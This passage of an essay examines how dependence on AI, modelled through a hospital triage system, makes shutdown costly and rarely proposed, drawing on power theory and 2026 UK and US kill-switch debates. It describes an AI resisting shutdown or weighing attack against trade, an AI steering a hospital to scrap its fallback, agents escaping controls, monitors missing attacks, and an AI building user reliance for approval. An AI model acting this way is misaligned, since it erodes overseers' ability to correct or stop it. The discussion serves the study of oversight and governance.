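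The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, an outage would do the most harm in its first days, when the hospital is deciding whether to turn the system back on.

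People can also do worse within minutes of losing an AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had an AI assistant at first, then lost it without warning and had to solve the last few problems alone. In all three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI did worse on those problems than people who had never had it.

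| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% |

The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because weak participants in the AI group could pass its entry requirement with the AI's help. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest. Its participants who had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11. In an outage, hospital staff might similarly give up on tasks they could still do. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes,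 so they are weak evidence of how skills change over years.

Other experiments have found similar effects. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with 52 novice software engineers in which those with AI access understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse without it, but an AI tutor designed to guide them largely prevented this. At least one other experiment detected no loss of skill.

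*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI, so better design could help prevent it. For instance, a hospital could have nurses rank patients before they see the AI's ranking. This would take time, but it would keep the nurses in practice and might reveal faults in the AI's ranking.

The hospital also can't judge how well its staff would manage without the AI by how well they work with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that, for people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles, performance with AI overstated how well they would do alone. They later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked.

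All these studies tested people who were still there to do the work. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. If a clinic reduced its number of readers to match, an outage would increase each remaining reader's work by nearly 80 per cent, even if none of them had lost skill.

### Spare systems and rehearsals

A second AI supplier may be easier to arrange than a trained staff. If the provider raises its price or withdraws the service, a rival's system worth 95 a day is a better fallback for the hospital than the staff, who are worth 85. But if both systems learned from similar records, both may rank elderly patients too low. Subtracting 25 for that harm leaves the present system worth 75 and the rival's worth 70, so the staff would then be the better fallback.

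Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how to stop failures from cascading through AI systems. The same trick might get past several models' safeguards, or misaligned systems might act together. A hospital's backup AI could then fail when the hospital needed it.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown because several bills before the US Congress could lead to one. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, points out that ordinary computer backups are not enough. A backup restores files, but nurses would still need to know how to prioritise patients in a full waiting room.

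Staff can learn this by rehearsing a shutdown. With a fallback of 40, the hospital loses 3 by running one ward out of twenty without AI for a day. Doing this once a year in every ward loses 60, as much as a full day's outage, but the hospital can choose quiet days and call in extra staff. If the drills raised the fallback by 10, they would save more than they lose only if the hospital expected to be without AI for more than six days a year. Most hospitals would probably expect fewer, so the better reason for drills is to measure the loss from an outage. A director who believes the loss is 60 may discover that it is 20, and that the threat to leave was already believable.

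### Giving the stronger party something to lose

Emerson noticed that the most valued members of a group are often the readiest to leave, because other groups want them too. Groups keep them by giving them status. Prestige works well because it is easy to give and many people value it highly. The stronger party then has more to lose, so Dab rises.

The hospital could do the same by becoming the provider's showcase customer, or by sharing its patient records, which raised the provider's dependence from 2 to 32 in the earlier example. The provider would then have a reason to keep the hospital happy, but the hospital would still lose 60 a day if the system failed.

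In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose something similar for AI systems themselves. They consider AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people and can pursue its own long-term goals. The company that owns such an AI will want to switch it off or retrain it if a replacement would serve the company's goals better. The AI, expecting this, has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

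Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. An off-switch can influence an AI's behaviour only if good behaviour makes shutdown less likely. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

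One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts can enforce small deals that leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace.

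Suppose trade is worth 1 a day to an AI that expects it to last 1,000 days, and a successful attack would be worth 600. The AI does better by trading. If people's contribution falls to 0.5 a day, trade is worth only 500 and the AI does better by attacking. The plan depends on people continuing to have something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to make this last longer than many people think, but they say these rights would not solve every problem. Mohseni's objection that people can be useful and still not earn enough to live on also applies here.

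Property could also make an AI less dependent. An AI with savings could buy computing power from someone else, which would weaken the hospital's hold over it. If the AI came to own the computer it ran on, the hospital might lose its legal right to use the off-switch. An AI that wants nothing would also have no stake in trade, whatever rights it had.

### Acting together

In Emerson's playground example, two children who depend on the same friend can agree to act together when dealing with that friend. The friend can then no longer turn to one of them when the other refuses. This is a coalition, and Emerson thought Marx was calling for one when he addressed the workers of the world.

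Emerson saw social rules as demands backed by coalitions. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but the faculty would side with the professor if the dean demanded a car polish. Regulators could limit an AI provider's power in the same way, by letting it charge for its service but forbidding it to cut off a hospital without notice.

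Customers can also form coalitions. The provider loses only 2 a day when one hospital leaves. If fifty hospitals leave together and the provider can replace only 1 of the 10 a day it earned from each, it loses 9 a day per hospital, or 450 in total, and should be willing to concede far more to keep them.

But each hospital would still lose 60 a day, or more if it had planned to send patients to a neighbour that is also boycotting the provider. Each would also prefer to keep its AI running while the others went without theirs, since it would get the corrected ranking anyway if the boycott worked. The provider could encourage this by offering a discount to the first few hospitals that came back. A coalition whose members have fallbacks worth 85 would be much harder to break.

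Coalitions of states have a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without a way to check compliance, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too. They favour deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival control over everyone else. Each state would in effect have an off-switch for other countries' AI. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to switch off one's own systems, because the outage would mostly hurt the rival, though the rival might retaliate.

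Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want countries to build a shared off-switch before they need it. This would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. Their research agenda lists about 400 questions on AI governance, including who should control the off-switch, who would give and carry out the order to use it, how many false alarms to accept, and whether a version covering only the United States would be worth building. They also suggest war games, joint military exercises and several independent ways to shut off each data centre.

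Barnett and Scher think the hardest part will be persuading decision-makers to build it. Countries have occasionally agreed to give up harmful technologies, as when the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they acknowledge that such technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful before the time comes to stop. The longer countries wait, the more each will have to lose, so they may find an agreement harder to accept.

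Barnett and Scher suggest giving the switch several levels. A level that stopped companies from training new models could leave the hospital's triage system running, so countries might agree to it sooner than to a general shutdown.

### Making the demands hurt less

People can also make an unequal relationship more comfortable without changing the balance of power, which Emerson called cost reduction. In his example, a young woman who badly wants to date is seeing a man who presses her for sex against her principles. If she lost interest in dating, he would no longer have power over her. If she changes her principles instead, this demand becomes less painful, but she has no defence against the next one.

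The hospital would be reducing costs in this sense if its staff came to think long waits for elderly patients were acceptable. They might then put the harm at 5 a day instead of 25, although the patients would wait as long as ever. The harm from an outage would still be 60, and the provider could ask for something else.

Cost reduction can be harmless. Emerson also applied the term to factories that become more efficient. If the provider wants records in a new format and the hospital automates the conversion, the demand takes less work to meet and nobody suffers. A fall in complaints about the AI could mean that the hospital needs it less, that the system has improved, or that people have got used to its faults. Measuring the outage cost again would at least show whether the hospital needs it less.

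### When the provider makes the same moves

The changes that narrow the provider's advantage when the hospital makes them will widen it when the provider makes them.

| Change | By the hospital | By the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Want less from the other side | Sort fewer patients with AI | Stop relying on the hospital's records |
| Find alternatives | Train staff or hire a second supplier | Sign up more customers |
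| Make the other side want more | Offer records or publicity | Add features the hospital comes to need |
| Remove the other side's alternatives | Join with other hospitals | Buy rival suppliers or hire the hospital's clerks |

Some of these moves look like generosity. Suppose the provider adds a free bed-planning tool worth 10 a day that the hospital's staff could not replace. The hospital now gets 110 a day, but what it would lose in an outage rises from 60 to 70. It is better off but more dependent, and refusing the tool would mean giving up 10 a day.

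An AI that acted as if it wanted to keep running could also weaken the hospital's fallback by advising it to scrap its old scheduling software. An AI with no such aim might give the same advice because the software is expensive to maintain. The hospital can't tell from the advice alone which kind of AI it has, but before it scraps the software, it can work out how much worse an outage would be without it.

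### What lowers the outage cost soonest

The quickest way to make a shutdown less disruptive is to shut down less of the system. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an emergency shutdown can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures cause more disruption. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident.

Suppose the hospital still has enough experienced clerks to run five of its twenty wards at the 85 level, while the other fifteen would manage only 40. Stopping the AI everywhere would lose 48.75 units a day, more than the 25 units of harm the faulty ranking does, so the director would leave it on. But stopping it only in the five wards with experienced clerks would lose 3.75 units and, if the harm is spread evenly, prevent 6.25. The director can therefore justify a partial shutdown immediately.

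The experienced clerks can then train colleagues from the next five wards, and the AI can be shut down in more wards as their staff learn. Once all twenty wards reach 85, stopping the AI everywhere means a loss of 15. Until then, the faulty ranking continues to affect patients in the remaining wards, and the provider has time to lobby the board.

A staged shutdown may not work if the wards compete for the same beds and the AI has to rank all their patients together. It is also a poor choice for an AI that is spreading or causing a disaster. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that had escaped its deployer's control might take several broad measures at once.

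The hospital could start printing its patient lists every night from tomorrow and decide within a week who may order a shutdown. A drill in one ward might take a month to arrange. Training staff or changing suppliers could take much of a year, since even the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

A coalition of hospitals would probably take even longer, and wouldn't by itself make an outage less damaging. But its members could share the expense of a fallback. Fifty hospitals could pay for one pool of trained clerks and send them wherever a system had stopped, as long as the hospitals didn't all have to shut down their systems on the same day.

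## How shutdown can be kept from coming up for decision

Training more clerks makes it easier for a hospital to do without a triage system, but someone still has to propose shutting the system down. If nobody does, the hospital can keep using a faulty ranking for years without ever deciding to. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether power can work by keeping a question from coming up for decision, and how anyone could tell.

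### Winning decisions and preventing them

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl treated A's power over B as A's ability to make B do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They would have kept to the right anyway, so he would have no power over them. A police officer who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them.

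Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the provider has a 25 per cent chance of correcting the ranking this year if the medical director says nothing, and a 30 per cent chance if the director demands it. The director's power over the provider in this matter is 5 percentage points.

A researcher detects this first face of power by finding an open disagreement, noting what each side wanted and seeing who got their way. Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961), and found that different people prevailed on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. But he warned that a senator who guesses how the Senate will vote and then votes the same way, whom he called a chameleon, will wrongly look powerful. A director who switches off a system that the provider was about to retire anyway would wrongly look powerful in much the same way.

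Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never start. They argued that a person or group also exercises power by helping to confine public discussion to matters that don't threaten them. They describe a professor who privately decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. The professor may be afraid of seeming disloyal, or expect hardly anyone to agree. Either way, the minutes will record no disagreement. Tumin and Edelmann's *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (2025) summarises this second face of power as control over which issues surface and who has a voice.

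The second face of power is keeping issues from coming up for decision, so a researcher can't study it by starting with decisions. Bachrach and Baratz proposed starting with an institution's rules and customs, asking who gains and who loses from them, and then finding out what happened to the losers' complaints.

Suppose a hundred hospitals use the triage system, and in thirty of them the ranking does more harm than an outage would. In ten of those thirty, someone formally proposes stopping it, and eight of the boards agree. A researcher who counts shutdowns will find eight. One who also studies the votes will find that people who want a shutdown win 80 per cent of the time, which makes them look powerful. Both researchers will miss the other twenty hospitals, which had good reason to stop the system but never discussed it.

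### Why nobody proposes it

Suppose the hospital's contract for the AI renews every April unless the hospital gives notice by December, and the budget has money for the AI but none for clerks. The managers can keep the AI by doing nothing, but to stop it someone has to write a proposal, find money for clerks and get the item onto an agenda before December. Stopping would therefore come up less often than continuing, even if the two were equally good for patients.

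Losing staff can also keep shutdown from coming up for decision. The head of scheduling, the person most likely to suggest going back to manual scheduling, left when the clerks did. The hospital lost part of its fallback, along with the colleague who knew how good it was and had a reason to speak up for it.

The route a proposal takes to the board matters too. Suppose a proposal to stop the AI has to pass the head of surgery, the finance director, the head of computing and the chief executive before it reaches the board. All four would have to cope with the outage, and each has a 70 per cent chance of letting the proposal through. If they decide independently, it has only a 24 per cent chance of reaching the board. If any one of them could send it to the board alone, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. Patients who wait too long because of the AI's ranking have no part in this procedure.

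The AI may also prepare the reports the board relies on. Suppose its monthly summary gives the average wait but doesn't break waits down by age. The board then can't see from the summary that elderly patients wait longest. When the contract comes up for renewal, the AI might list three options: renew for one year, renew for three years at a discount, or add bed planning. The list leaves out ending the contract, possibly because the AI learned from earlier reports that never mentioned stopping, and not because it is protecting itself.

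Tumin and Edelmann argue that AI systems now decide which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases come first in an investigator's queue. By the time people make a visible decision, the system has already filtered out many possibilities. They call this "pre-emptive power" and consider it a new face of power. Their essay is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such filtering changes a decision. The novelty is also debatable, since a committee secretary has always been able to leave something out of the papers. But an AI can do this in thousands of hospitals at once, and it may be harder to ask why something was left out.

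AI companies face a version of this problem when they use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. When it misses an attack, staff have no reason to consider stopping anything.

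### Control, caution and habit

Silence about shutdown can have very different causes.

| Cause | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate agenda control | The chair strikes out an item on stopping the AI to protect a friend at the provider | Earlier drafts of the agenda, messages, people who remember the item |
| Anticipated reaction | A ward manager expects the finance director to be angry and says nothing | Confidential interviews, proposals that someone wrote and never sent |
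| Habit | The idea hasn't occurred to anyone | Surprise at the question, and no resistance once someone asks it |

The political scientist Carl Friedrich drew attention to anticipated reactions before the Second World War. Anticipated reactions make power hard to see, because the person whose reaction others fear may do nothing and may not even know that they fear it. The finance director might have welcomed the ward manager's proposal, in which case the manager stayed silent because of a mistaken belief about the director.

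Of the ways shutdown can be kept from coming up for decision, habit is the least like an exercise of power. The provider gains from it, but nobody has stopped anyone from raising the question. Dowding would call the provider lucky rather than powerful. Habit can still keep a harmful system running for as long as a conspiracy to prevent shutdown could.

A hospital could learn why shutdown never comes up by putting "Should we stop using the triage system?" on the agenda of every quarterly meeting. If the cause was habit, people will start discussing the question. If they were afraid, they may stay quiet in the meeting but answer an anonymous survey. If someone was keeping the question off the agenda, that person will probably try to have it removed, and a regulator may have to require it.

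A stronger rule makes stopping the default. OpenAI changed its procedure for alarms after its agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reports that staff must now pause the activity when the monitoring system raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause therefore doesn't depend on someone being willing to suggest it. A hospital could do something similar by signing contracts that lapse unless the board votes to renew them. Stopping by default works best where a brief stop does little harm. If an emergency department had to pause triage for every unexplained alarm, its staff would soon turn the alarms off.

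### An adviser that people are free to ignore

If the AI only drafts reports, the director can always ignore them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines how much this freedom protects people who come to rely on advice by using it.

In the model, a person follows the AI's advice with probability *ε* in each round, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change *ε*:

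*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, two such messages raise *ε* from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19.

Oberman defines a person's power as the best result they can guarantee whatever the AI says. In the simplest example, the person can do something difficult worth 1 or something easy worth 0. Without the AI, they would always do the difficult thing. If the AI recommends the easy one, they can guarantee only 1 − *ε* per round on average, where *ε* is the share of behaviour that follows the advice. After those two messages, that is 0.81. Oberman identifies the first face of power with *ε* and the second with the drop in what the person can guarantee.

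The main result concerns an AI whose reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and loses some approval now, but a reliant user questions later answers less and rates them more highly. Suppose such a message loses 0.1 of approval and raises *ε* by 0.01, which adds about 0.01 of approval in every later round, and the AI counts each round 5 per cent less than the one before. The later gains total 0.097 after 14 more rounds and 0.102 after 15, when they first exceed the loss. The AI's best strategy therefore includes building reliance only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds.

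If the conversation never ended, Oberman's formulas imply that this AI would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop once the user followed about 47 per cent of its advice. If it discounted each round by 1 per cent, it would stop once the user followed about 90 per cent. The rewards for each message are the same in all these cases, so a developer who tested the AI only in short conversations could miss the problem.

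Suppose the director reviews the triage system every quarter, using options that the AI drafts, and the AI never lists a shutdown. If the director accepts the draft unchanged 47 per cent of the time, they can be sure of considering a shutdown in at most 53 per cent of reviews, even if the AI's advice is excellent. In Oberman's model, an AI that always recommended what the person would have chosen would do no harm, but the person would be just as exposed to a change in its advice.

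A check at launch doesn't solve the problem, because it measures *ε* before the AI's messages have raised it. A fixed cap on *ε* that the conversation cannot change limits how much of the guarantee people lose. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses harm already done, and both give up some useful advice. Resets may also be hard in practice, since wiping an AI's memory doesn't change a director's habit of trusting it. Oberman allows for this by letting some reliance survive a reset.

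The results are theorems about a simplified world, and Oberman doesn't estimate *ε* for any real user. The person in the model either follows the advice or ignores it, whereas a real director might read the draft, notice what is missing and think of a better option. The proof that more reliance always weakens the person's guarantee assumes that the AI could recommend anything the person might do. Oberman also leaves out the loss of skills and any change in what people want (the third face of power).

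The model only partly matches Bachrach and Baratz's account. They were interested in how fear, procedure or custom keeps a complaint from becoming an issue. A shrinking guarantee describes the result of such a process and would look the same whatever the cause. Still, the model shows that an AI that only gives advice can narrow what people are able to secure without forbidding anything or sending any single message that looks suspicious.

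### The kill-switch dispute in Britain and America

The 2026 argument over compulsory off-switches is a rough test of these ideas. In Britain it began before the summer, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The clause would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

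The clause would make shutdown hard to forget by requiring data centres to rehearse it and the government to report every six months on what might cause an emergency. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to explain it to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but one who considered a shutdown and decided against it would not have to tell anyone. The clause also wouldn't cover a triage system that ranks elderly patients slightly too low, because the harm would never reach the threshold.

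The House of Commons considered Sobel's clause on 16 June together with more than a dozen others. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the opening speeches, by the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins and by Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, were about other proposals. The kill switches MPs mentioned were ones that foreign suppliers might hold, for example in buses that Norway and Denmark had imported from China. Onwurah also cited the American order of 12 June that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5. None of this shows that anyone suppressed Sobel's clause, since a crowded timetable would have the same effect.

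MPs voted openly that day on a different proposal, which would have made the government publish a plan for reducing reliance on foreign technology. They rejected it by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, 2026, under the same title). This is the kind of evidence Dahl relies on, because two sides wanted different things and one of them won.

By September the campaign had moved to the House of Lords. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) names the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI among the campaign's backers. Clement-Jones called the switch a "vital safety net". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. That fits the hospital's case, where a working switch was of little use without a fallback.

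The UK government rejected the proposed "kill switch" clause on 11 September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", since blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Parliament could still pass the clause, but government opposition made that unlikely.

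This argument about how far the switch reaches is a good one against relying on a British switch to stop a dangerous model built in California. It is weaker where the danger comes from British organisations using the model. If a faulty system were endangering patients in British hospitals, blocking it in Britain would help them wherever its developer was based.

Ministers were meanwhile seeking a power close to an off-switch for other purposes. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order certain organisations that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable them, if they posed a risk to national security. Ministers could also forbid an organisation to disclose such an order, and a researcher who counted publicly known shutdowns would then miss some.

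Ministers were plainly still thinking about control of AI in October, when the government went further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment from the same week more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

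In December, dependence became an explicit reason not to act when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow the most advanced AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Reynolds told the BBC that losing access "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

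This looks like an anticipated reaction on a national scale. Reynolds only had to expect that a company might withdraw its models from Britain, and no threat was needed. But Reynolds gave the reason on television, where opponents could dispute it, while nobody can dispute the reason of a ward manager who says nothing.

Labels can also discourage people from raising a subject. In later work, Bachrach and Baratz described how opponents can discredit a demand by calling it unpatriotic or socialist instead of answering it. "Doomerism" could work this way. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that the minister also criticised "boomerism" and asked for a middle way, so it is weak evidence of an attempt to silence anyone.

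In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The ability to throttle a system may prove more useful than the ability to shut it down. An official can more easily propose slowing a system for an afternoon than turning it off, because fewer people will suffer and object. But such a law doesn't oblige anyone to raise the question of using the switch.

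### Borrowed money

AI companies and their lenders have made large commitments on the assumption that the machines will keep running. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds. The same month it announced a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data centre in Louisiana, financed largely with debt.

Debt changes who suffers from a shutdown and how soon. Suppose a data centre earns 10 units a day and spends 2 on electricity and staff. If its owner has no debt, the owner loses 8 a day in profit during a shutdown, which is bearable for a while. If the owner also owes lenders 6 a day, those payments continue while the machines are off. An owner with 60 in savings and no other income runs out of money after ten days.

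Missed loan payments shift losses from the owner to the lenders without adding to society's total loss. But they give the lenders, and the pension funds and insurers that finance them, a reason to oppose a shutdown. Loan agreements may require the owner to consult the lenders first. A minister who wanted a three-week stop would also have to consider that the data centre might be bankrupt by the end of it. If many owners had borrowed from the same banks, a long shutdown could damage businesses that had never used AI.

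Money that a company has already spent is a poor reason to keep a system running, since the money is gone whether or not the system stops. Executives may find this hard to accept, especially if they approved the spending. Borrowing can also make a company consider shutdown, because before making a loan, a careful lender will ask what happens if the system stops. That may be the first time anyone at the company has had to answer the question.

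### Whether silence proves anything

People have discussed shutting down AI openly. Peers, MPs and newspapers argued about it for months, and Axios quotes President Trump as saying that people will always have something to stop a robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." The US government has also acted, suspending Fable 5 and removing Claude from the Pentagon. All this counts against the view that dependence has already made shutdown unmentionable.

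Even when legislators spend a year debating emergency shutdown powers, a hospital board may never discuss its own AI contract. The public argument was mostly about catastrophes and national security, where a shutdown would be rare and the reasons dramatic. Much less of it concerned routine cases, such as a hospital or benefits office that ought to stop using a mediocre system.

But perhaps boards don't discuss shutdown because there is nothing to discuss. Critics of Bachrach and Baratz, notably Raymond Wolfinger and Nelson Polsby, argued that researchers can't study events that didn't happen. Countless things fail to happen in any city, and a researcher who picks one and attributes it to power may only be showing what they think people should have wanted.

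In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, whereas East Chicago had several. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done little openly to prevent a law, and argued that its reputation for power was enough to keep people quiet.

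The comparison makes the claim testable, but Gary's residents may have thought about their jobs and sensibly decided to put up with the smoke. Similarly, a director with good judgement would not propose a shutdown if the ranking did 25 units of harm a day and an outage would do 60. Silence is suspicious only when the ranking clearly does more harm than an outage would, say 80 units against 60, and still nobody brings up a shutdown.

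A health ministry could test whether hospitals are keeping AI systems they should shut down by requiring half of them, chosen at random, to hold a board vote every year on each system. If those hospitals stopped far more systems than the others did, and their patients did better as a result, the other hospitals had probably missed worthwhile shutdowns because nobody raised the question. If the boards examined the figures and nearly always voted to keep the systems, most directors had probably been right not to raise it.

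## How reliance can change what people want

A hospital board that votes every year on whether to keep its triage system may keep it because the members no longer mind what it does. Suppose the medical director objects in the first year that the system ranks elderly patients too low, is used to the ranking by the third, and considers it good practice by the sixth. The director can still stop the system, and the board would still listen to a complaint, but the director no longer objects to the ranking.

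### Power over wants

Shaping what people want is the third face of power. Lukes introduced the idea in a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Power* (2005) with two new chapters that correct and defend it. Dahl had looked for open disagreements. Bachrach and Baratz had also looked for complaints that never reached a decision, and if they found none, they presumed that people agreed with the way things were. Lukes objected that this presumption rules out by definition the possibility that power produced the agreement. People may have no grievance because they can't imagine an alternative, because the arrangement seems natural, or because they have learned to value it.

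To show that power shaped what someone wants, a researcher has to establish what the person would otherwise have wanted and how the change came about. When two sides disagree openly, the losing side has already said what it wanted. When they don't, the researcher needs indirect evidence. Lukes's test is what people would choose "under conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular independently of the power in question. By this test, the director is the one who judges their own interests, but only when free of the provider's influence.

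Lukes looked for evidence in periods when control weakened, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in what people do when they get a chance to escape. In India, low castes often adopted the customs of Brahmins to rise, which the caste system in theory forbade, and many Untouchables converted to religions that preached equality. This suggests that many people did not accept their rank, even though the system can look like general agreement about who ranks above whom. Lukes accepts that such evidence is never conclusive.

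In 1974, Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the later chapters, Lukes withdraws part of this definition as a mistake, because powerful people can also serve the interests of others and because each person has several interests that may conflict.

Lukes also warns against two errors. The "exercise fallacy", an error in the 1974 definition, equates power with its use, which makes someone who gets their way without acting look weak. The "vehicle fallacy" equates power with the resources behind it, such as wealth or weapons. These resources don't guarantee power, since the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and still did not get what it wanted.

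An off-switch is a resource of this kind, so having one doesn't prove that the director has power over the system. The third face also explains how a hospital could seem to gain control by lowering its goals. In the first year the director gave the present ranking 60 points and a corrected one 90. If the director now gives both 90, the director seems to have complete effective power, although elderly patients wait as long as before. Whether the director is in control depends on which year's preferences we use.

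### Four reasons not to want a shutdown

The director may be right to keep the system. It gives the hospital 100 units of value a day, compared with 40 from the paper fallback, and someone who has seen both may reasonably prefer the system. The director may also have changed their mind after learning something new, perhaps from a trial showing that the elderly patients at the bottom of the list rarely came to harm.

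People who are attached to an AI system value their relationship with it as well as the work it does. A ward manager who has talked through every difficult night shift with an AI assistant may want to keep it even if another would do the job equally well.

A third possibility is that the director gave up wanting a corrected ranking because it seemed unobtainable. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and illustrates it with the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Lukes repeats the economist Amartya Sen's example of a 1944 health survey of widows and widowers, taken the year after the Bengal famine. The women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition, but only 2.5 per cent of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the men. If patients adapt in the same way, those who wait longest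 could report no complaints in a satisfaction survey.

Finally, the system or its provider may have influenced the director, for instance through monthly reports that leave out waiting times by age. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, suggest that an AI that keeps the full history of a relationship can also influence a person by choosing which episodes to bring up, while the person has forgotten most of them. After six years, the system may hold the only convenient record of how well the clerks used to do. Influence can also come from outside the hospital. Bahrami (2025) applies Lukes's idea to the stories about AI that influential people spread until they seem like common sense. Both papers are conceptual and measure no effects.

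Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make people resigned to their situation. Lukes replied that deliberate manipulation sometimes works, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. Lukes thinks a drug company exercises power over the public when it sells a dangerous drug whose effects it could have discovered, but that cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. An AI provider that collects ratings from its users could usually find out whether its product is making them complacent, so it would have trouble claiming that it couldn't have known.

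These causes can occur together. Suppose a careful trial finds that an outage does 60 units of harm a day, but the director says only a harm above 80 would justify stopping. Real benefit explains 60 of the 80. The other 20 could come from attachment or influence, or from a benefit the trial failed to measure.

### Use and closeness

Most research on attachment to AI concerns conversation rather than practical uses like a patient list. But Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, argues that closeness can also grow out of practical use, and cites two studies. Kim reports that in the first, of 301 US adults, practical use came before emotional closeness. But that study measured everyone at one point in time, so it can't establish which came first. People who already felt close to an AI may have started using it for more tasks.

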